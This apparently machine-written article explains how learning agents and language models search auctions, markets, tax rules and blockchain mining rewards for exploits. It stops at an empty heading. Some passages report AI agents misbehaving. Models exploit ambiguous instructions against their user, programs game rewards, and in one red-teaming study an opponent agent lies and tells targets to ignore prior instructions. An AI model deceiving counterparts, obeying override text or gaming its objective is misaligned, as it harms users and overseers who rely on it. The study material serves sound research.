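# Stress-testing institutional rules against strategic AI agents before deployment

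## What it means to stress-test rules

A stress test of rules is a search for ways to profit from a market, auction, tax or regulation while defeating its purpose. Designers run the search on a model of the rules before the rules take effect, when they can still redraft them to fix any weakness found. The searchers may be volunteers playing for money in a laboratory, or computer programs that learn by trial and error which moves are most profitable.

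A stress test examines an institution's rule system, the rules that determine what participants may do and what they gain from it. An auction's rules set who may bid, when bidding closes and what the winner pays. An income tax's rules set what counts as income, who owes the tax, at what rate and by what date.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued for testing tax law this way in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). Tax lawyers and accountants already search the law for loopholes for their clients. Schneier argued that software could do the same to a bill before the vote, and that a legislator, a watchdog or a newspaper could run it. Publishing the results would bring the loopholes into the debate while legislators could still act on them, though it would not close any by itself. Schneier also saw a danger during the transition, because the same software could find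 loopholes just as well in laws already in force.

### Why rules leave their purpose partly unsaid

A rule has to attach its consequences to conditions that somebody can check, such as a date, a price, a place of residence or the order in which bids arrived. The purpose behind the rule is usually harder to check. Legislators may want each household to contribute according to its means, but a tax office sees only declared income and a few supporting documents. The checkable conditions stand in for the purpose, and where the two don't match, somebody can satisfy one without the other.

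Economists and lawyers have long studied this problem in contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do and receive in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists reasons why hardly anyone can write one. People cannot foresee every circumstance, thinking through and drafting terms for the remote ones takes more effort than it seems worth, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither party means it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Parties also leave some gaps deliberately because they expect to renegotiate or trust a judge to fill them later with better information.

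The same paper draws a parallel with the reward function of a learning program, the formula that sets how much each action is worth in each situation. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing video game, expecting it to race. The program learned to score highly by circling a group of targets and never finishing the course. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need a correct reward for every possible pair of input and output.

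Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge a limit to the parallel: taxpayers and bidders have their own aims, whereas a program has whatever aim its designer wrote down. This difference is convenient for a stress test. The tester can write down the participant's likely aim, usually profit, and use the program's tendency to satisfy that aim in unwelcome ways to search for weaknesses in the rules.

### Exploits and what resembles them

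An exploit is a course of action that benefits a participant under the rules while defeating the rules' purpose. A typing error in the US tax law of 2017 classed military death benefits as earned income and left bereaved families with surprise bills of $10,000 or more. This defect was not an exploit, according to the Belfer Center essay, because nobody could use it to pay less tax.

A computer can calculate the profit, but someone has to judge whether the conduct defeats the rule's purpose. HMRC, the British tax authority, makes this judgement every year when it estimates how much tax goes unpaid. According to its *Background quality report* (2025), HMRC measures the tax due by the letter of the law together with its own interpretation of what Parliament intended. A stress test needs a comparable measure, such as lost revenue or a price far above cost, and will miss any exploit that doesn't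 affect that measure.

Four kinds of conduct can raise a simulated participant's earnings in ways the designers dislike, and they call for different remedies.

A café owner who leaves cash takings off the tax return breaks a rule and commits tax evasion. Properly applied, the rules would give the owner no benefit from this, so the gain depends on nobody checking. More audits or heavier fines might help, but clearer drafting would not. A model that includes the chance of an audit can usefully show that evasion is profitable, but that finding concerns enforcement.

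A loophole is an exploit that complies with the wording of the rules. For example, an office worker asked to put "some paper" in the printer adds one sheet. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) takes this case from earlier research on human behaviour, which distinguishes adding one sheet from both filling the tray and refusing. In a survey in the workshop paper *Loopholes*, parents reported such behaviour in children from about the age of five or six. In taxation, using a loophole is usually called avoidance, which HMRC's *Measuring tax gaps 2025 edition* (2025) describes as bending the rules for an advantage that Parliament never intended. For example, a 2017 American law capped the deduction for property taxes from 2018, so some taxpayers tried to pay their 2018 bills before the end of 2017. Within days of the year's end, the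 tax authority ruled out most of these prepayments. Such a change, made to close a particular exploit, is called a patch.

Collusion is joint conduct from which no participant could profit alone. For example, if only one of two neighbouring petrol stations raises its price, drivers go to the other, but if both raise their prices and keep them up, both earn more. An explicit agreement to fix prices breaks competition law in most countries, so it is also rule-breaking. Tacit collusion needs no agreement or communication, because each owner can see the other's posted price and learns that cutting their own leads the other to do the same. A stress test with only one learning agent cannot discover collusion.

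*Profiting from an error in the simulator.* The simulator is the program, or language model, that computes what each action leads to under the rules. Suppose a racing game reproduces a real circuit, and a player finds a barrier that the car can drive through. The fast lap that results is not evidence about the real circuit. An agent in a simulated market can likewise earn a fortune from a misplaced minus sign in the code. The agent has then exploited the simulator rather than the rules. Designers may respond by patching a rule that was sound, and the agent has no reason to keep looking for real weaknesses while it can profit from the error.

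### Reinforcement learning, language-model agents and equilibrium

Reinforcement learning is the standard method for training a program by trial and error. At each step the program observes a *state*, chooses an *action* and receives a numerical *reward*. For a simulated bidder, the state might be the item's value to the bidder and the current price, the action a bid, and the reward the value minus the price if it wins and zero if it loses. The *policy* is the program's way of choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to make actions followed by high rewards more likely, with the aim of raising the expected total reward over time. Nobody has to tell the program which strategies exist. In 2015, a program given only the controls and the score of the video game Breakout learned to tunnel through one column of bricks and bounce the ball off the wall behind.

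A language-model agent makes its decisions with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with or without further training for the task. Testers can describe the rules to it in ordinary words, without first turning them into code. Choi and colleagues tested whether such models would exploit an ambiguity against the person giving the instructions. They told each model to keep as many objects as possible but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave away only one object in 318 of 480 trials, although it always answered correctly when asked whether the user wanted more than one. Another experiment used tax and card-game rules of the form "A and B or C", whose meaning depends on where the reader puts the brackets. Each rule appeared twice with the payoffs swapped, so a model that kept to one reading would score in the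 middle on average. Some models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, changed their reading to suit the payoff. Because the prompts created the conflict of goals, the results show more about whether models can exploit ambiguity than whether they are inclined to. Far stronger models have since replaced all of those tested.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, from which nobody can gain by switching alone. For example, suppose two bidders compete in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, and each one's value for the item is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. If the rival always bids half its value, a bid of *b*, up to 50, wins with probability *b*/50, and a bidder with value *v* can expect to gain (*v* − *b*) × *b*/50. This is largest at *b* = *v*/2, so bidding half is the best response to a rival who does the same, and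 the two strategies form an equilibrium. With *n* bidders, the equilibrium bid is *v*(*n* − 1)/*n*. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, each bidder does best to bid exactly *v*, whatever the others do. A participant's regret is the amount it could still gain by switching, which is zero in equilibrium. Long rulebooks are rarely simple enough to solve with algebra like this, which is one reason to let learning agents search. Rules can have an equilibrium and still be bad, because everyone using the same loophole can be an equilibrium.

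### Testing rules, testing models and designing rules

A stress test of rules uses AI agents only as instruments for finding flaws in the rules, which are then patched, whereas a company's safety test examines an AI model in order to change the model. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) describes a similar method that could be confused with a stress test of rules. An automatically optimised opponent plays four economic games against an AI agent, guided only by its own profit, and searches for any strategy that exploits that agent. The rules of the games stay fixed, and the repair is a new set of instructions in the target agent's prompt. Nathan Lambert made a similar proposal for robots in Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug*, in which a learning program would choose the pile of objects and the speed of the conveyor belt, and would be rewarded when the robot failed.

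Computers can also design rules. Phelps, McBurney and colleagues spent years trying to automate the design of auctions, using evolutionary methods and several learning agents at once. A design program searches for rules that meet a target, such as revenue, while a stress test keeps the rules fixed and searches over what participants might do. The two can alternate, but the designed rules still need testing because the target is a formula used as a proxy for the rules' purpose.

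### The auction laboratories

Regulators tested rules on people well before they could test them on software. In autumn 1993, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began writing rules for auctioning radio spectrum, which the government had previously assigned by administrative decision. The first auction took place in July 1994. Prospective bidders had hired consultants and were promoting rules that would favour them or hold back their rivals. Laboratory experiments provided evidence from outside this lobbying. *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (Plott, 1997) describes how they were used to choose the broad rules, develop the software and run the first sales. Plott notes that the government had settled the structure of the licences and the timetable before the experiments were brought in.

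Researchers at the California Institute of Technology ran more than 130 trial auctions for the FCC and other bodies. Ledyard, Porter and Rangel (1997), in *The Results of Some Tests of Mechanism Designs*, used these data to compare the FCC's format, which sells all licences at once over many rounds, with selling them one after another and with a combinatorial auction, which lets bidders bid for packages. In easy conditions the FCC's format allocated licences to the bidders who valued them most, and it beat one-by-one selling. The published version, *Experiments Testing Multiobject Allocation Mechanisms* (1997), reports that the combinatorial auction did better in environments built to "stress test" the procedures. The stress came from demanding market conditions, and bidders were not specifically assigned to look for exploits.

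A later trial came closer to the modern idea. Cybernomics, the FCC's contractor, wrote *Plans and Procedures for the Experimental Testing* for a planned auction of the 700 MHz band with package bids. Under the plan, human bidders would have a financial reason to find weaknesses. Each of 15 bidders would receive a private value for each of 12 licences and for some packages, and would keep the difference between that value and the price paid, converted at one real dollar per million experimental dollars. Anyone who found a software error would receive a separate bounty. Cybernomics also built a second system, with a different solver, to recalculate the winning bids. A mismatch would suggest faulty software, but if a trick was profitable and both systems computed the same result, that would suggest a flaw in the rules. Daily reports would list potential loopholes as well as errors. The FCC's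 *Auction Test Data* records an auction of this kind at the University of Arizona on 17 and 18 August 2000, with paid graduate students as the bidders.

Auction rules did not always account for problems already seen in laboratory experiments. In early spectrum auctions, bidders jumped far above the required minimum, retaliated by bidding on licences a rival wanted, and hid signals in their bids. In 1997 the FCC fined Mercury PCS $650,000 for ending its bids in digits that disclosed its strategy to competitors. The economists David Porter and Vernon Smith, quoted in the Knowledge Problem blog post *FCC Auction Design*, observed that such conduct may have surprised the FCC but that experimenters had seen it many times in the laboratory.

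Learning agents make it cheaper to stress-test rules. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 auctions with language-model bidders for less than $400, or under 40 cents each. At that price, a designer can test many drafts of a rule with different numbers of bidders and patterns of demand, whereas a laboratory might manage only a handful. Student subjects go home after two days, but a program can replay the same auction for as long as someone pays for the computing, and it will try moves that a person would think pointless. However, agents are less realistic than human subjects. In second-price auctions, for example, people tend to bid above their value, whereas most of the models that strayed from the theoretical bid went below it.

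The value of the trade depends on the answers to three questions. The first is what such searches find when designers apply them to blockchains, prices, trading venues, taxes and legal text, and what designers can learn from a null result, a search that ends without an exploit. The second is whether people and firms go on to do what the simulated participants did. The third is whether rules patched against today's agents would hold up against far more capable ones.

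## How a learning agent searches for an exploit, and what a result shows

### From rulebook to strategy

A search starts with a simulator of the rules. For a spectrum auction, the tester has to turn a manual of 50 pages or more into a program that takes in bids and returns prices and winners. d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the choices this involves. Odd tie-breaking rules and elaborate eligibility conditions make an auction hopeless to analyse on paper, but they hardly make learning more difficult. The size of the auction does, because if bidders have *B* possible bids in each of *r* rounds, the number of paths through the auction grows like *B*<sup>*r*</sup>. Ten bids over ten rounds already make ten billion paths. They advise modelling two or three products and setting prices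 so that bidding ends within ten rounds. A single product would be simpler still, but many of the rules would then never apply.

The tester next chooses the action space, the set of moves the simulator lets an agent make. The tester can shrink it by rounding bids to whole dollars or by offering a short menu such as "repeat the last bid" and "drop out". Any such cut may remove a move that an exploit needs. For example, letting bidders bid only for packages they want would exclude every equilibrium strategy in some auctions, even though the restriction seems harmless. As a compromise, the tester can let the agent depart from the menu a limited number of times per auction.

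The agent also needs opponents and a payoff, usually the value of what it wins minus what it pays. If the tester fixes the opponents' strategies, the agent faces an ordinary optimisation problem, but if several agents learn at once, they adapt to one another and may learn to collude. When d'Eon and colleagues let every bidder see the others' values, the simulated auctions often ended in a single round because the bidders coordinated in a way that real bidders could hardly manage. The researchers recommend hiding each bidder's values from the others and making opponents choose a random move about 1% of the time during training, so that no agent learns to depend on perfect cooperation.

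One common search algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each move, it shifts the estimate slightly towards *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′). Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in that state, and *γ* sets how much future rewards count. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries a random one.

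The search produces a strategy that earns some amount of money. To find out how it does so, the tester has to replay the strategy and record what it does in each situation. Nobody can judge whether that behavior defeats the purpose of the rules until this is done.

### Regret

As a formula, the regret of participant *i* is

regret<sub>*i*</sub>(*σ*) = max<sub>*s*′</sub> *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*′, *σ*<sub>−*i*</sub>) − *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*σ*<sub>*i*</sub>, *σ*<sub>−*i*</sub>)

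Here *σ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the participant's current strategy, *σ*<sub>−*i*</sub> is everyone else's, *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is the participant's expected payoff, and *s*′ ranges over all the strategies it could use instead.

Suppose a bidder values an item at 10 and faces one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. In a first-price auction, a bid of *b* wins with probability *b*/10 for a profit of 10 − *b*, so it earns (10 − *b*) × *b*/10 on average. An honest bid of 10 always wins but earns 0. A bid of 5 wins half the time for a profit of 5, so it earns 2.5 on average, and no other bid does better. Honest bidding therefore has a regret of 2.5. In a second-price auction, the honest bid always wins and the bidder pays the rival's bid, which averages 5, so the bidder earns 5 on average. Bidding less would not lower that price and would only lose some profitable auctions,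 so honest bidding has a regret of 0.

The measured regret depends on which alternatives the tester includes. If the agent in the first-price auction may bid only 8 or 10, its best alternative to honesty is 8, which earns 1.6, so the tester measures a regret of 1.6 instead of 2.5. If it may bid only 10 or more, the tester measures a regret of 0 and might conclude that the auction rewards honesty. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) states the general rule that adding strategies can raise the measured regret of a given set of choices but never lower it.

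Positive regret alone does not show an exploit. Sellers who choose a first-price auction expect bidders to bid below their values, so the regret of 2.5 should not be surprising. It would matter if the designer had relied on honest bids, for example, to learn what the item is worth.

### Building a game out of simulations

The example took the rival's behaviour as given. In most institutions, a rival's behaviour depends on what it expects others to do, so the tester has to work out all the strategies together. Empirical game-theoretic analysis does this by simulating a limited set of strategies against one another, entering the average payoffs in a table and solving the table as a game.

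Wellman and colleagues give the example of three bidders competing for three items in successive first-price auctions. Each bidder works out how much the next item would add to what it has already won, and bids 30%, 50% or 70% of that amount. Three bidders with three strategies make 27 combinations, but only ten are distinct because the bidders are interchangeable. Wellman and colleagues simulated each of the ten 10,000 times. When all three bid 30%, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who switches alone to 50% earns 44.2, and one who switches alone to 70% earns 28.9, so no bidder gains by switching. This is the only equilibrium of the small game. It remains an equilibrium when 40% is added as a fourth strategy, because a bidder who switches alone to 40% earns about 50.5. These figures don't show whether adding 20% would overturn it.

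To answer such questions, analysts add an outer loop in which they search for a strategy that beats the current equilibrium, put it in the table and solve again. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, uses deep reinforcement learning for the search, meaning that a neural network represents the agent's policy. Regret can rise before it falls. Wellman and colleagues show a game with four strategies where the successive equilibria have regrets of 3, 4 and 5, measured against all four strategies, and the regret drops to 0 only when the last strategy is added. An analyst who ran out of time after the third equilibrium would therefore be left with the one that has the highest regret.

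Chance can also produce false results. In 100 randomly generated auction games, Wellman and colleagues found many false equilibria when they simulated each combination of strategies only 100 times. The false equilibria steadily disappeared as they raised the number of simulations per combination to 1,000.

### Refuting equilibria in a simulated stock market

The outer search can also test a published equilibrium. The tester has every other agent play its equilibrium strategy and lets one agent learn. If that agent finds a strategy that earns reliably more than the equilibrium strategy would, the published strategies were not an equilibrium. Michael Wellman's group at the University of Michigan has done this repeatedly for the continuous double auction, the format the main stock exchanges use. In this format, traders can post offers to buy or sell at any time, and a trade happens as soon as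 two offers match.

Wright (2016), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, took equilibria from an earlier study of a market with 25 traders and a market maker, a dealer who always offers both to buy and to sell. The traders used "zero intelligence" strategies, which demand a random profit from within a fixed range and mostly ignore the state of the market. Wright replaced one trader with a reinforcement learner. To check that the learners could find an improvement when one existed, Wright also set them against badly chosen mixtures of strategies. They found improvements there, raising the average payoff in one market from about 194 to 232. Against the equilibria, they found no statistically significant gain. Some of their strategies looked better at first, but the advantage vanished when Wright simulated them again, since the top score among many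 noisy candidates is often due to luck.

In the original market, a coin toss decides whether an arriving trader must buy or sell. Wright ran a second version where the learner could choose, and this one change to the action space reversed the result.

| Average visits per trader | Equilibrium payoff | Best learner, coin toss decides | Best learner, free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.74 | 65.55 | 117.90 |
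| 2 | 231.88 | 242.24 | 385.13 |
| 5 | 426.65 | 422.70 | 561.23 |

Being free to choose whether to buy or sell is most valuable when traders make the fewest visits, because a trader with a single visit cannot wait for the coin toss to go their way. Wright notes that this freedom gives the learner an unfair advantage over the other traders. But people on a real exchange make this choice themselves, so the coin toss exists only in the model.

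A later study by Wright and Wellman, *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, kept the coin toss and still found gains. They computed equilibria for 101 sets of zero-intelligence strategies and trained a Q-learner against each distinct result for a million simulated trading sessions. The learner beat all 20 supposed equilibria. Where the set had held eight or ten strategies, though, it gained only between 4 and 5 on average, roughly 1% of the 462 or so that traders earned in the equilibria over all ten strategies. Against one of these equilibria, the learned strategies usually asked for slightly less profit per trade than the other traders did, but asked for more on about a quarter of their visits.

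In *A Financial Market Simulation Environment for Trading Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mascioli, Gu and colleagues (2024) used a neural network and three million simulations to train an agent that beat the equilibrium traders by 8%, 12% and 11% in three markets. When they let two such agents adapt to each other through PSRO, the regret fell from 143, on a payoff of 1,259, to almost nothing within a few rounds. They suspect it fell so fast because only two of the 25 traders were learning.

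None of these agents found an exploit, because trading more skilfully does not defeat the purpose of a stock exchange. In broadly similar markets, one search found no detectable gain, another found about 1% and a third found about 10%. The market settings differed, so we cannot attribute the last figure entirely to the neural network, but a tester who had stopped after the first search would have been too confident that there was nothing to gain.

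### Spectrum auctions with learning bidders

d'Eon and colleagues applied the method to a decision that auction designers really face. In a clock auction, the auctioneer announces a price for each type of licence, bidders say how many they want, and the price rises wherever demand exceeds supply. Sometimes several bidders ask at once to give up licences of the same type. Granting every request could leave licences unsold, so the auctioneer takes the requests in random order and stops when demand has come down to supply. In Canada's auction of the 3500 MHz band, the auctioneer dealt with one bidder's whole request before moving to the next. The alternative is to split all the requests into single licences and shuffle those.

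In the simulated auction, two bidders compete for one full licence and four partial ones, each with 60% of the full licence's bandwidth. Both have been asking for three partial licences, whose price has risen, and each may now want to drop two of them and take the full one. Under the Canadian rule, one bidder switches and the other keeps asking for three partial licences. Under the alternative, the most likely outcome is that each drops one partial licence. Bidders may not increase their total demand from round to round, and dropping one partial licence does not make enough room under that limit for the full one, so both end up with less spectrum.

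Two learning algorithms played this auction in 1,000 training runs with various values for the bidders, and 976 runs ended at or near an equilibrium. Under the alternative rule, the bidders learned never to attempt the switch at the same time. When each bidder was unsure enough about the other's values, this could lengthen the auction and raise more revenue, but with the licences going to less valuable uses. Bidders who knew each other's values behaved much the same under both rules.

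The designer would have reached the opposite conclusion with naive bidders, who ask for whatever is most profitable at current prices. In that simulation, the alternative rule often left a licence unsold and raised less money. This difference is a good reason to let simulated bidders learn. But the finding with learning bidders did not hold in a larger auction with a third bidder, a fifth partial licence and faster price rises. There, the Canadian rule produced longer auctions, higher revenue and a better allocation. Real spectrum auctions can have dozens of bidders, so a regulator can't use either result to decide which rule to adopt.

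### Language models that revise their own strategy

The learners described so far improve by adjusting numbers, which are the entries in a table or the weights of a neural network. A language model can improve without changing its weights if a program keeps rewriting its prompt and retains the versions that earn more. *Profit is the Red Team* uses this method to improve a profit-seeking opponent that plays against another AI agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played the opponent against six target models. In each of five rounds, the program wrote three variants of every surviving prompt, played each variant against the target and kept the four with the highest average profit. Nobody gave the opponent a list of attacks or judged its messages.

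The four games are simple, and all of them let the players send each other free text. In ultimatum bargaining, two players divide 100 and each has a cost of 30. In a first-price auction, both bidders value the item at 30. In bilateral trade, a buyer who values a good at 80 bargains with a seller whose cost is 40. In the last game, two contributors who would each gain 70 from a public project must together pledge at least 100, or the project fails and both get their money back.

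Before the search, the opponent earned between 20 and 22 in ultimatum bargaining, about half of the 40 left after costs. Afterwards it averaged between 39 and 65, depending on the target. The average was above 40 against five of the six targets, so those targets accepted losses when they could have refused and lost nothing. The opponent's profit also rose against every target in the other three games.

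It did this largely by lying. In one bargaining game it claimed that the display had swapped the two players' shares, so an offer of 95 to 5 in its own favour was really the reverse. In an auction it posed as a proctor and announced that any bid above 3 was invalid. The paper describes the tactics as mostly negotiation rather than the usual hidden instructions that hijack a model, but several of its own examples tell the target to ignore its earlier instructions.

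To harden the targets, the researchers collected the worst episodes, asked each target model to summarize its mistakes in a short list of rules, and put the list at the top of its prompt. In ultimatum bargaining, this turned an average loss into a gain for all six targets. GPT-5.2 went from −13.1 to 9.3. However, these tests used the same opponent the targets had faced when they made those mistakes. The paper offers only preliminary evidence on opponents that had a chance to adapt. Most of the hardened targets held up against them, and a minority needed more rounds of training.

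These losses are failures of the agents, not the rules, because a player who is offered 5 can always refuse. But the lies were sent as free text, so a rule designer might still ask whether bidders need to exchange messages before a sealed-bid auction.

With the settings above, the prompt-rewriting search tries a few dozen prompts, whereas the neural-network trader needed millions of simulations. Its result is also easier to inspect, because anybody can read the winning prompt. A language model has already learned many of the ways people cheat, which saves time but may steer the search towards familiar tricks and away from strange ones that a learner without that knowledge would find by chance.

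### What a find proves and what a null result leaves open

When a search turns up a profitable strategy, the tester can replay it with fresh random draws. If the profit persists, the strategy works in the model, however crude the search that found it. A null result is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that this learner, with these moves and this much computing time, found nothing. As d'Eon and colleagues point out, the best strategy a learner finds sets only a lower bound on regret, because the true best strategy must do at least as well.

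Games small enough to search completely are an exception. In the two-bidder spectrum auctions, d'Eon and colleagues could check every alternative open to each bidder. In 904 of the 1,000 runs they found a regret of exactly zero, which proves that no bidder in the model could gain by switching alone, though two bidders might still gain by switching together. But with just three bidders, the same check finished within an hour for only 46 of 100 runs of the better algorithm.

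Wright's approach makes a null result more informative when a complete search is impossible. If a learner has found improvements in comparable cases, its failure to find one gives better grounds for confidence than the same failure by a learner with no record. Testers of institutional rules can build such a record with a back-test, which checks whether the search rediscovers exploits known from history. Researchers ran this kind of test on SquirRL, a learning program that looks for attacks on blockchain mining rewards.

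### Four ways for a search to mislead

*A bug in the simulator* can look like an exploit, as with the barrier that the racing car could drive through, and learning agents are known for finding such bugs. In 2019 OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to use a flaw in how the physics engine handled contact between objects to force the ramps out of the playing area, so that the seekers could not use them. In 2018, researchers at the University of Freiburg reported that an agent playing an old Atari game had found a sequence of moves after which the score rose rapidly towards a million while the game stayed on its first level.

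An economic simulator can mislead in the same way even when its code has no mistakes. d'Eon and colleagues at one point stopped their auctions after a set number of rounds and penalised every bidder if the limit was reached. Weak bidders, who would otherwise have won nothing, learned to threaten to keep bidding until the limit, and stronger bidders gave up a licence to avoid the penalty. This threat depended entirely on a stopping rule that no real auction had, so a tester who reported it as a weakness of clock auctions would have been wrong. Testers can avoid this error by checking each step of an exploit against the actual rulebook.

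*A missing action*, by contrast, hides exploits that do exist. In the simulated stock market, the learner's gain appeared only when Wright let it choose between buying and selling instead of leaving that to a coin toss. More computing time would not have revealed it. Testers can look for such gaps by asking people who know the institution what they would do that the simulator does not allow.

*A wrong payoff* can mislead in either direction. Suppose a weak bidder will be outbid by a stronger rival whatever it does. If its payoff is value minus price, it earns zero whether it drops out at once or stays in to drive up the rival's costs, so the learner has no reason to prefer either. A real telecoms company might be glad to see a competitor overpay. During training, d'Eon and colleagues broke such ties with a small penalty for bids that strayed from the most profitable package at current prices,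 and they removed the penalty when they measured regret. The penalty makes the results tidier but also steers the simulated bidders away from spite. The researchers suggest repeating such studies with spiteful and risk-averse bidders to see whether the findings hold.

*A weak search* misses exploits that the simulator allows and the payoff rewards. In the three-bidder auctions, d'Eon and colleagues tested two algorithms under the same rules, moves and payoffs. The first kept a separate record for every situation a bidder could face, and its three bidders' regrets never added up to more than 0.03 in the runs they could check. The second used a neural network that they had tuned on the smaller auctions. It had worked well there, but in the larger ones the total regret was above 3 in almost every run they could check and above 10 in most, which means that its bidders were overlooking profitable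 moves that the rules allowed.

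## Blockchain mining rewards: a simulated attack and a real one

Simulating a blockchain leaves less room for error than simulating an auction or a tax, because the blockchain's rules are already a program and the tester doesn't have to translate a rulebook into one. Blockchains also have an unusually well-documented exploit by a single participant. Researchers worked it out in theory in 2013, a learning agent rediscovered it in 2019, and a group of miners tried it on a live currency in 2025 while outsiders recorded the results.

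### How miners earn rewards

A blockchain is a public log of payments, stored as a chain of blocks. Miners compete to add the next block by solving a puzzle that takes a vast number of guesses. A miner whose block stays in the log earns new coins and the fees attached to that block's payments. A miner with 10% of the computing power should find about 10% of the blocks. Bitcoin's software resets the puzzle's difficulty every 2,016 blocks so that a new block appears every ten minutes on average.

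Sometimes two miners solve the puzzle at nearly the same time and the log splits into two branches. Miners are supposed to work on the longest branch they know of, or on the one they heard of first if the branches are equally long. When one branch pulls ahead, everyone abandons the other, and the blocks left on it, known as orphans, earn their miners nothing.

These rules are meant to pay miners in proportion to their computing power, so that nobody gains by gathering more and more of it into one group, which could control the log if it had a majority. The rules also require miners to publish each block as soon as they find it. The software can check that a block is valid and which block it follows, but not when the miner found it, so it cannot check whether miners follow this rule.

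### Selfish mining, move by move

Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, showed how to profit from this gap. In selfish mining, a pool of miners finds a block, keeps it secret, and starts work on the next one while everyone else is still trying to fill the secret block's place in the chain.

If the honest miners find a block before the pool finds its second, the pool immediately publishes its secret block, creating two branches of equal length. The pool mines on its own block, and so does a share *g* of the honest miners, those who heard of it first. If the pool finds the next block, it collects two rewards. If an honest miner finds it on top of the pool's block, the pool and the honest miners get one reward each. If an honest miner finds it on top of the honest block, the pool gets nothing.

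If the pool finds its second block before the other miners find their first, it has a safe lead of two. It keeps mining in secret and releases one block for each block the others find. When its lead shrinks to one, it publishes its remaining blocks. Everyone then switches to the pool's longer branch, and the other miners have wasted their work on the shorter one.

The pool also wastes some of its work, but a smaller share than the other miners do. By Eyal and Sirer's formulas, if *g* = 0.5, a pool with 30% of the computing power finds 300 of every 1,000 blocks, and about 258 of those survive. The other miners find 700, and about 531 survive. The pool loses 14% of its blocks and the others lose 24%, so the pool ends up with 32.7% of the surviving blocks.

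At first the pool is worse off, because it earns 258 rewards instead of 300. But the log has grown by only 788 blocks in the time that 1,000 should have taken, so the software makes the puzzle easier. Once blocks arrive at the normal rate again, the pool earns about 327 rewards in the time it would have earned 300 honestly. *Bitcoin under Volatile Block Rewards* (Sarenche, Nikova and colleagues, 2024) explains that if every block pays the same, a selfish miner in Bitcoin loses money for at least the first two weeks.

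In the long run, the strategy pays if the pool's share of the computing power is above

(1 − *g*) / (3 − 2*g*)

and below one half. If no honest miner sides with the pool in a tie, *g* = 0 and the threshold is 1/3. If half of them do, it is 0.5/2, or 1/4. If all of them do, it is zero and a pool of any size can profit. The 30% pool from the example would end up with only 27.3% of the blocks at *g* = 0, so it would do better to mine honestly.

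Eyal and Sirer thought a pool could push *g* close to 1 by planting many fake participants in the network to pass on its blocks quickly. They proposed a patch under which a miner who hears of two equal branches picks one at random. This would set *g* to 0.5 and raise the threshold to a quarter. They warned that some pools were already bigger than that and predicted that profit-seeking miners would join a selfish pool until it controlled the currency.

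### SquirRL and the lone attacker

Eyal and Sirer designed their strategy by hand. Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar later computed the best possible strategy for a lone attacker by listing every situation, every move and the probability of each next situation, then solving for the best move in each. This exact method soon runs out of memory because it stores a table with an entry for every pair of situations and every move. The Ethereum blockchain used to pay for some orphaned blocks as well, so an attacker there had more to keep track of. Even with secret branches capped at 20 blocks, modeling Ethereum takes about 291,600 situations, and with four moves a full table would have about 340 billion entries. The method also assumes that everyone except the attacker behaves in a fixed way, so it cannot handle several attackers who adapt to one another.

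Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *SquirRL*, replaced the table with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. A designer who uses SquirRL first writes a simulator of the reward rules and decides what the agent can observe and do. In Bitcoin, the agent observes the lengths of its secret branch and the public one, and whether it is in a position to force a tie. It has four moves:

- abandon the secret branch and join the public one
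- publish enough blocks to overtake the public branch
- publish just enough to tie with it
- keep mining in secret.

The designer then sets the number of attackers and each one's computing power, and finally picks a learning algorithm and a reward, usually the attacker's share of all mining rewards. Hou and colleagues expect most of the effort to go into the simulator. They recommend starting with one attacker to find the most harm a given amount of computing power can do to honest miners, then adding a second and a third to see whether the attack still works when attackers compete.

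The best strategy for a single attacker was already known, so that test was a back-test. With *g* = 0.5, the agent learned to mine honestly when it had less than 25% of the computing power. Above 25%, it learned to withhold blocks, and its share of the rewards came within 1% of the optimum. SquirRL also rediscovered a known equilibrium in a game where two mining pools send members to sabotage each other. On Ethereum, where nobody had computed the optimum, its strategies earned more than the published attacks.

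The Bitcoin result is good evidence that the search works, but weaker evidence about whether a tester would have discovered selfish mining from scratch. The four moves came from earlier research on the attack, and Sapirshtein and colleagues had proved that a lone attacker needs no others. The designer of a new blockchain would have no such proof and would have to think of withholding blocks before the agent could try it.

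The learner also seems to have missed some small gains. *Survey on Strategic Mining in Blockchain* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists a threshold of 23.2% from the exact method and 25% from SquirRL. *Efficient MDP Analysis for Selfish-Mining in Blockchains* (2020) points out that a threshold found by SquirRL can only be an upper bound, and that its gap from the true threshold is unknown. Hou and colleagues accept this limit in the conference version, *SquirRL* (2021), where they compare their program to a fuzzer, a tool that finds bugs in software by feeding it many odd inputs but cannot show that none remain.

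### Several attackers and an impossible result

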